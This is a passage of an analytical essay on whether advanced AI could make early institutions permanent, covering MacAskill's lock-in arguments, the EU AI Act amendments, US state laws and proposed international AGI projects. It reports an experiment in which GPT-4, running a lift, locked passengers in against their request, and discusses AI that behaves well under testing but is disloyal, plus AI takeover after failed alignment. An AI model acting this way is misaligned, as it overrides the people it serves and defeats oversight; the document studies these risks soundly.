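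The annual chance that someone makes their rule permanent might not stay fixed, because people could build safeguards against it. The paper replies that if such attempts are always very unlikely to succeed, the world has already stabilised in one respect. That is fair, but it means that a lasting defence of open politics also counts as stability, which makes the conclusion less alarming than it first sounds.

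### MacAskill's case for persistent path-dependence

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events in the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to have extremely lasting effects. He uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. He mostly avoids the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, while the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course but never do.

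MacAskill's concept is broader than path dependence in the narrow sense, because it would include an AI-enforced constitution that lasted, even if it was as hard to change on its first day as a million years later.

His account of how AI could enforce a constitution follows the earlier paper closely, but he says more about treaties. Two countries could bind the AI systems that run their armies and police to a treaty, provided each could verify how the other's systems worked. Such a treaty would provide the outside enforcer that Elster thought societies mostly lack, and the two governments might want it even if neither hoped to dominate the other.

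MacAskill expects several familiar causes of change to weaken. Leaders might live indefinitely or leave behind AI systems that closely imitate them. People could also choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children, so a new generation would no longer bring new opinions.

The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer, suggesting that most dictators face more pressing threats to their rule than old age.

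MacAskill also expects less disruption from rivals. One country might come to dominate the rest, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. He thinks the second is plausible between star systems, though he adds in a note that ideas could still spread between them. New technology would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had discovered nearly everything.

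MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100 units, with even odds. Variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer could put the odds at about 79 to 21 either way. On this estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain. MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and does not derive it from a model.

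### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could make its rule permanent even if it lacked the technology to do so at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can probably keep power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It is path dependence in the narrow sense, since each period in power makes the leaders harder to remove.

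The argument that advanced AI could make early institutions permanent depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. If the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, ten stages take 10,230 years and twenty take about 10.5 million.

| Chance of failure in successive stages | Survive ten stages | Survive twenty stages |
|---|---|---|
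| 20% every time | 11% | 1% |
| 1 in 5, 1 in 6, 1 in 7 and so on | 29% | 17% |
| 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each time | 65% | 65% |

The chance of survival eventually falls to zero in the first two rows, even though the risk declines in the second. In the third, it levels off at about 65 per cent. Even the first row favours the leaders, because it spreads the same 20 per cent chance of failure over longer and longer stages. That chance is about 2.2 per cent a year over ten years, but only about 1 in 23,000 a year over the 5,120 years of the tenth stage.

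MacAskill explains in a note that a regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if the risks it faces add up to a finite total over all future time. This requires the risk per year to fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed. A constant risk per doubling stage corresponds to 1/*t*, so it narrowly fails this condition. The second row shows that falling slightly faster than 1/*t* may not be enough either.

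He gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, including better surveillance and advice from highly capable AI, but does not estimate how fast. The early stages matter most in any case. In the third row, the leaders have a 35 per cent chance of ever losing power and a 28 per cent chance of losing it within the first thirty years. During those years they would probably still depend partly on human supporters and on institutions they had not designed.

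### Rivals and resistance

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made a similar argument and drew some of the best criticism. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) replies that immortality does not bring control of the world or stable values. Immortal beings could keep competing with one another. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change, and old software tends to stop working well. Hanson thinks the takeover MacAskill describes could happen only if one AI system suddenly leapt far ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent bad values from becoming permanent might itself make some values permanent.

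In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) criticises the premise of an earlier version of *AGI and Lock-in* that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. He finds this utopian because it would be close to world peace. MacAskill had used China's Hundred Schools of Thought as an example of a period when values were still open. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped different ideas survive. He would therefore like more attention to institutions that keep power divided.

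Finnveden and colleagues can answer that they needed the agreement only to show that a permanent institution is feasible. MacAskill's argument doesn't require the agreement. He expects AI to speed up research so much that a small lead could become decisive, and he thinks a country could first entrench its own regime and become dominant later. In a passage from his book that Hanson quotes, MacAskill treats conquest as perhaps the most likely way for one set of values to prevail.

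These replies are weaker against Hanson. The surest way for an institution to preserve its values is to avoid new ideas and technologies, but a government with serious rivals would fall behind them if it did this. It could stagnate without danger only after defeating its rivals or becoming safe from attack. The most secure argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, that an institution can stay stable by stagnating, therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the institution is dominant.

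People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which humans gradually lose control to AI for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out the opposition that the danger would provoke. He is responding to other authors, but the criticism also applies to escape velocity, because people who believe that a government will soon be impossible to remove have a strong reason to act while they still can.

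### Whose reading of the rules

AI developers already train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method proposed by the company Anthropic, a model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, show how much the effect of such principles depends on interpretation. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When passengers asked for the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

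Courts have ways to limit such disagreements, including precedent and appeals, but He and colleagues find little comparable in AI training. They tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from the WildChat dataset. Rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of AI judges agree more often, and so did telling the judges how to interpret the rules.

More careful drafting can't remove the problem entirely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that any rules or principles meant to guide future conduct will be somewhat vague. *Living constitutions* (2026) borrows from legal theory the idea that a text leaves some outcomes undecided, so interpreters have to decide them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that using AI may itself change what words like "harm" and "honesty" mean in practice, so that fixed principles no longer fit the conduct they were meant to govern.

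Finnveden and colleagues would answer that a stored mind can judge cases its founders never considered. If the answer is unclear, a central interpreter can choose one for the other systems to follow. This would probably prevent a split within the institution, but the chosen answer may not be what the founders meant.

It may be unclear which founders to ask. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But in 1791 the two disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Madison had also opposed equal votes in the Senate, which the Constitution protects more strongly than almost anything else. An AI that followed his opinions would sometimes disagree with one that followed the document. The founders would have to settle such questions before storing the AI, but they may have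 been able to agree only because they left those questions open.

### Whether the AI would stay loyal

Finnveden and colleagues admit that in 2023 people knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. But they think founders who wanted permanence would face a relatively easy version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and they would not have to control anything much more intelligent than themselves. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems and take as long as it needed to inspect its own. Small errors might not matter, since an AI that enforced a weapons ban could misjudge a few borderline cases and still stop every serious violation.

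Testing could miss a disloyal system, however, because the system might behave well until it met a situation that testers could not simulate, such as a very long series of events. The paper suggests supervising systems whenever something unprecedented happens and examining their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. According to the paper, an institution willing to pay for it could more likely than not develop AI that is transparent enough for such examination.

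Majority voting among copies of an AI system removes errors that differ between them, but every copy would share a flaw in the original, and each reset would restore it. The founders would therefore need to get the first system nearly right, perhaps during a race that left them no time for slow inspection. Only founders who were already dominant could count on having that time.

If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think rule by AI systems with goals nobody intended is more likely than a return to ordinary politics. Doubts about alignment are therefore a good reason to question whether founders could make their own rules permanent, but a weaker reason to expect that later generations will be able to choose their own institutions.

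### The record of failed attempts

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed, as these examples suggest, but replies that this doesn't mean they always will. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of instability can end, but it doesn't show that history will settle in the same way.

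Finnveden and colleagues reply more specifically, listing causes that brought down past states, including invasion, succession and rebellion, and explaining how a dominant institution run by AI could remove each one. But the institution would have to remove nearly all of them. If five independent causes each bring down 1 per cent of governments a year, a government lasts about 20 years on average. Removing four of the causes raises the average to 100 years, which is still far from permanent.

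To have at least a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its total risk of ending below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year, which is already slightly too high. They think an AI civilisation would face less danger, since pandemics would not affect it and nuclear power could keep it running if dust blocked the sun. They may be right, but no human institution has come close to meeting this standard, so their view can't be checked against history.

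### What carries over from older institutions

Increasing returns should still operate under advanced AI, because they don't depend on who enforces the rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the ideas of Arthur and North to a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In its model, values can become locked in without any ruler intending it, and values held by people with many connections spread especially widely.

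The effects of rules would also continue to drift as circumstances changed. Even if an AI preserved the list of permanent Security Council members, those members would become a smaller share of the UN as more countries joined.

The biggest difference from earlier institutions is that AI could stop people from putting old rules to new uses. If an AI that preserved the drafters' views had made the final decisions about what the UN Charter meant, the Security Council might never have adopted the practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. AI enforcement could also prevent people from replacing one institution with another, as Americans did when they drafted the Constitution in 1787. It would not depend on soldiers and officials, who could change sides in earlier regimes.

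Giving AI a role in law would not necessarily make early institutions permanent. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write and interpret laws as well as obey them. He thinks legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle, but also easier for AI agents to reshape.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders could also design an institution to resist every source of change except a few they endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against making today's opinions permanent because doing so would risk preserving mistakes nobody can yet see.

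*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes a benign use of escape velocity. The leading country in AI could pause development for a month and extend the pause if decision-makers wanted more time. Or it could invite every country to a month-long constitutional convention, which might adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. Jacob Watts commented that leaders who want power have an obvious reason to extend their rule, but it is less clear why undecided people would keep choosing longer periods of reflection. He also thought that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions might amount to gradual lock-in. As with Intelsat, much would depend on which rules applied if the year ended without an agreement.

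## How far early AI rules already constrain later ones

People still write, amend and enforce AI rules, so any path dependence in them should come from set-up costs, adaptation and vetoes, as in older institutions. The most ambitious of these rules, the European Union's AI Act, came into force only in August 2024, too recently to show whether reversal has become much harder. But governments have already revised or revoked several early rules, which gives some evidence about which parts are easy to change.

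### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU safety law for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. In that system, lawmakers set general requirements, standards organisations work out the technical details, and manufacturers must show that a product complies before they sell it. For some products, an outside testing body must confirm that they comply.

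The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It classes other uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants and serving as a safety component in regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The rules for chatbots and image generators are mainly about transparency, and most other systems are subject to almost no requirements.

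General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme poorly because they have no single use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers kept the risk classes and added a separate chapter for such models, which is layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht writes that the Act almost failed at this stage, as political leaders reopened compromises that officials had reached when AI seemed a marginal issue.

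Europe had alternatives to a product law. In 2023 Britain chose to leave AI to its existing regulators, and later that year France, Germany and Italy wanted general-purpose models to be subject only to codes of conduct. But conditions favoured a product law, because the EU has broad powers to harmonise rules for its single market and already had the standards organisations and testing bodies that such laws need. The Act's structure therefore came partly from decades-old European laws.

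### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation was the first formal amendment to the AI Act. Lawmakers were in a hurry because the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to start six days later.

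| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers ensure a sufficient level | Employers take measures to support it |
| Banned practices | Eight | Two more, covering sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material |
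| Machinery | Directly under the Act's high-risk rules | Under machinery law, which must adopt matching requirements |
| EU AI Office | Supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model | Also covers firms in the same group and AI in the largest online platforms |

The dates were easy to change because hardly anyone was ready to meet them. Standards organisations had not finished the technical standards, and some governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or guidance was available, with a latest possible start date for each set of duties. Lawmakers dropped the trigger and made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when to comply, but if the standards are late again, only another law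 can postpone the duties.

The procedure helped too. Changing the Act takes a Commission proposal, a majority in the European Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. No single government can block a change, whereas any one of them can block moving the Parliament's seat from Strasbourg. The process took about eight months.

A delay can still have lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and their providers may keep selling new copies. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without meeting the requirements, while a rival product launched a month later would have to meet them. The exemption is limited, because companies revise software often and systems intended for public authorities must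 comply by August 2030. But the sixteen-month delay gave companies more time to qualify for it.

The Act's structure changed much less. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the political deal as keeping the main provisions and the risk-based approach. Lawmakers added the new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, to the existing list of prohibited practices. Machinery makers escaped direct regulation under the Act, but the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so most of the content of those requirements should survive.

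The computing threshold is easier to change than the dates or the structure. The Commission can revise it unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months. This power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless either of them opposes renewal. If nobody revises the threshold, it will cover more models as companies train them with more computing power.

The AI Act therefore passes the first two tests of path dependence, but it is too early to say whether it passes the third. The AI Office has gained powers that it may want to defend, and the amendment created a detailed classification for testing bodies to use. Both could make the Act's structure harder to change. But most companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so they have not organized much of their work around them. The structure may also have survived simply because neither the Commission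 nor a majority of governments wanted to replace it. Path dependence would be better tested if a future majority wanted to abandon the risk classes after companies had spent several years complying with them.

### Presidential orders and state laws in America

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone, just as Biden had been able to adopt the rule alone.

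The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

New York then adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting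 in 2028.

Later states copied much of the earlier design and made it stricter. Copying saves work for legislators, who can start from a text that another state has already debated, and for companies, which can reuse a safety framework they have already written. These savings reflect the set-up costs and coordination effects that North described, and they make further laws of the same kind more likely. They do not make the laws hard to repeal, since each legislature can still repeal its own by an ordinary vote.

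Congress could override all state AI laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois still adopted its law seven months later. The spread of state laws could make federal pre-emption either less or more likely, because each new law gives another state a law to defend but also gives companies another reason to ask Congress for a single national rule.

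AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may therefore begin work before the standards are final, and the people writing the standards may find it easiest to adopt what the auditors already do. If so, an agreement that companies can leave at will might still shape a later binding law.

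### International bodies and the states outside them

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from a Berlin think tank, explains that negotiators avoided detailed rules because they could soon become outdated and could deter some governments from joining. Each member may choose whether and how to apply the obligations to private companies, and national security uses are exempt.

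These compromises probably help the treaty adapt but weaken its effect, as GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) concludes. They also mean the treaty places few limits on later choices. A government that joins can satisfy its general principles in many ways, and the treaty does not yet specify how anyone will check compliance.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members. Its first members will then design a conference to review how governments carry out the treaty, and this may be the more important founding choice. They could require public reports and independent checks, or very little. Governments that join later will inherit these procedures, so GPPi urges the EU to ratify early. China, India, Russia and most developing countries took no part in the negotiations. The United States signed under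 Biden, but GPPi considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely.

The United Nations has a wider membership but has given its new AI bodies less authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the dialogue cannot bind anyone. Neither body prevents governments from choosing a different arrangement today, but governments that later want a stronger AI agency may prefer to extend bodies that already have members and a timetable.

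States that are absent when others write the rules may end up bound by them. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, call this "governance dependency" and think much of Africa is at risk of it. They read 35 speeches and official statements, along with the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union. All thirteen countries strongly emphasized economic development, but six gave little attention to safety. Hardly any discussed longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

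This is good evidence that African governments have had little part in making the rules, but it doesn't show that they will be unable to change them later. Iluobe and Selvan mostly assume that early arrangements will become hard to reverse. The risk seems greatest for technical standards, because companies may not bother to supply a small market that demands its own version. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African settings, partly because of differences in language and infrastructure. But a country can gain from borrowing a tested rule if it remains free to adapt it.

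### Whether early AI companies can entrench themselves

Governments may lose the ability to change AI policy even if the laws are easy to amend. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the political economist Steven Callander (2025) describes a race between policymakers learning about a technology and an industry gaining political power. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that lobbying is the obstacle to late regulation.

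In his account, policymakers learn what harm AI does mainly by seeing people use it. But wider use also gives the industry more money, employees and public support with which to resist regulation. By the time policymakers know what rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it.

Slowing the industry's growth might not help policymakers pass new laws. Suppose they will understand the harms once the industry reaches a size of 100 units, but the industry can block new laws once it reaches 80. If growth halves, both points come later, but the industry can still block laws before policymakers understand the harms. The outcome changes only if policymakers understand the harms when the industry is smaller, or if the industry has to be larger to block laws.

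Callander proposes two ways to weaken the link between economic and political power. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, although the industry might later capture the agency. Or they could keep the sources of political influence in separate companies, for instance by ensuring that the richest firms aren't also the ones with the most employees and the most popular products.

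He also argues that politics can entrench a technical approach. The first companies to succeed in the market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers who expect this have a reason to copy those methods. The resulting uniformity benefits only the early companies, unlike the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road, which benefits all drivers.

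The chapter's argument is theoretical, and its main example of political influence is the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections. The evidence on AI so far is mixed. Companies have not stopped three large states from passing laws. Anthropic endorsed California's bill, while investors and executives elsewhere in the industry financed a campaign group that opposes separate state rules. Callander thinks such divisions would be a good outcome, because rival lobbyists tell policymakers more than a united industry would.

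The law shows even less sign of protecting the early companies' technical approach. The thresholds in Europe and California apply to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, as the leading companies' models are. A newcomer that achieved the same results with much less might avoid the strictest duties. Standards that describe how to build or test a model would be more likely to have the effect Callander fears, and Europe's are still unfinished.

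### An AGI project on interim terms

Some researchers think governments should found a new institution before AGI arrives. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, whose founders accepted American control on temporary terms. The coalition's founders would be the United States, the four other English-speaking countries with which it shares intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the supply of computer chips. These nine countries would pay companies to build AGI for a joint project, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside it.

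Votes would follow ownership of the project:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the rules on training models | 10% |
| Other countries and companies, which would buy shares in stages | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the aim is to give the allies real influence over a few decisions while leaving daily control to the United States. This should make the project quicker to run and easier for the United States to accept. It might also need the allies more than it did in 1964, because they make some of the equipment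 needed to produce advanced chips.

The two-thirds vote might protect the allies less than it seems. Companies that buy shares would get no votes. If they bought all of the 23 per cent, or if nobody had bought any of it yet, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds. The allies would then depend entirely on the second requirement, that six of the nine founders agree. MacAskill includes it in his main proposal, but the draft treaty in his appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total would keep the United States at 52 per cent, below the two-thirds threshold.

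In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) think that if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it is in effect a world government. Nobody today knows how to design a good one, so they want the first arrangement to be temporary and expect people to design a better one later with AGI's help. They want each country's votes to be fixed, because countries might otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. They also want votes to be weighted, because with one vote per country, people in about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American.

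The paper's main argument for a coalition is that it is less likely to become a dictatorship. In a deliberately simple model, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocratic power. If four leaders must all agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But this assumes that the four are independent and have equal control. The chance would be much higher if the same political movement came to power in several countries, and it would still be 20 per cent on questions that the United States could decide alone. Ebenezer Dukakis, who commented on the paper, thought global institutions should be able to survive several failures at once, especially failures with a common cause.

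The interim terms are premised on the possibility that the project becomes a world government, and the most serious objection to them is that it might then be too powerful for anyone to replace. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, which is a very high bar. The renegotiation could therefore come several years after the project had gained a decisive advantage over everyone else.

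At Intelsat, the members who wanted new terms gained bargaining power over time, because they could leave and were learning to build their own satellites. In an AGI project, whoever controlled the most advanced AI would probably grow stronger instead. The allies would have agreed not to train rival models, so they would have little to gain by leaving. The draft also doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree to anything else.

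MacAskill proposes some physical safeguards. All the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so using it would require the consent of two thirds of them. These measures could give the allies bargaining power that does not depend on building a rival. But the measures would have to work against a member that had AGI's help and might find another way to obtain the model or build new data centres. Holding the renegotiation at an agreed level of capability well below AGI would be safer, though the members would then know less about what they were designing.

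An automatic lapse would also be dangerous, because if the project's legal authority ended without a successor, whoever had physical control of its models and data centres might keep them. MacAskill is unsure about the plan. He worries about bureaucracy, concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be, and says he doesn't currently intend to pursue the research further.

### Building AGI through existing companies

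In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. This would avoid founding a new public body, and Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" because it relies on existing company law and property rights. A government could move towards it by encouraging foreign investment and promising not to nationalise the companies.

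Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would spread the gains from AI more widely than an American government project. If every American owned an equal stake in the project and nobody else owned any, the Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96, where 0 is perfect equality and almost 1 means one person owns everything. He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and people too poor to buy shares would still have almost no direct say.

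*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, reports several other objections. Governments may not keep their promises to investors, and the model does little by itself about misuse or AI that escapes human control. It also doesn't suit anyone who wants to pause development. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to debates about AI risk, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the danger to humanity. Bostrom replies that governments could add safety measures and higher taxes, and that the model should be compared with other plans that have a realistic chance of adoption.

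Like the coalition, open investment is meant to be temporary, but it is likely to create defenders. Bostrom wants influential people in many countries to own shares partly so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the companies. That would reassure investors, but it would also enlarge the interest group that Callander thinks policymakers are racing against. If governments later decided that superintelligent AI needed public control, they would have to overcome shareholders around the world and any treaties they had signed to protect those shareholders. The model also includes no date for reconsidering the arrangement.

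### Whether anyone can build the institution in time

Leicht doubts that governments will create a meaningful international institution for AI before the technology arrives. The United States leads in AI and sees little to gain from accepting limits, and smaller powers lack the influence to insist on them. Both the United States and China would also have to let outsiders inspect closely guarded systems. Governments disagree about how much AI matters, and their views change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A treaty that began with concern about jobs might collapse when its members began to see AI as a military technology.

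He expects governments to act only after a shock, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race its leaders can no longer afford. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could not pay for the race and America had little need to continue it. He advises researchers to prepare short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt during a crisis.

The evidence so far mostly supports him. The Council of Europe produced a binding treaty only by leaving out national security and making the rules for companies optional. The EU passed a much stronger law, but its members already had a common legislature and court, which other countries lack.

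Waiting for a crisis has drawbacks that Leicht partly acknowledges. He notes that leaders at Versailles in 1919 ignored their experts and made disastrous mistakes under political pressure. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right about how quickly the first AGI project could become dominant, the crisis might also come too late for other governments to have much influence. Leicht's argument doesn't require them to be wrong, because he claims that governments won't act earlier even if they should.

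The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. MacAskill also says his plan is mainly valuable as something to have ready if political opinion suddenly changes. He has drafted a complete institution, while Leicht wants parts that leaders can adopt separately. Smaller measures would be easier to agree on in a hurry and probably easier to replace, especially if each came with an end date. But the coalition is meant to stop any one country or company from gaining control of AGI, and a narrow agreement could not do that.
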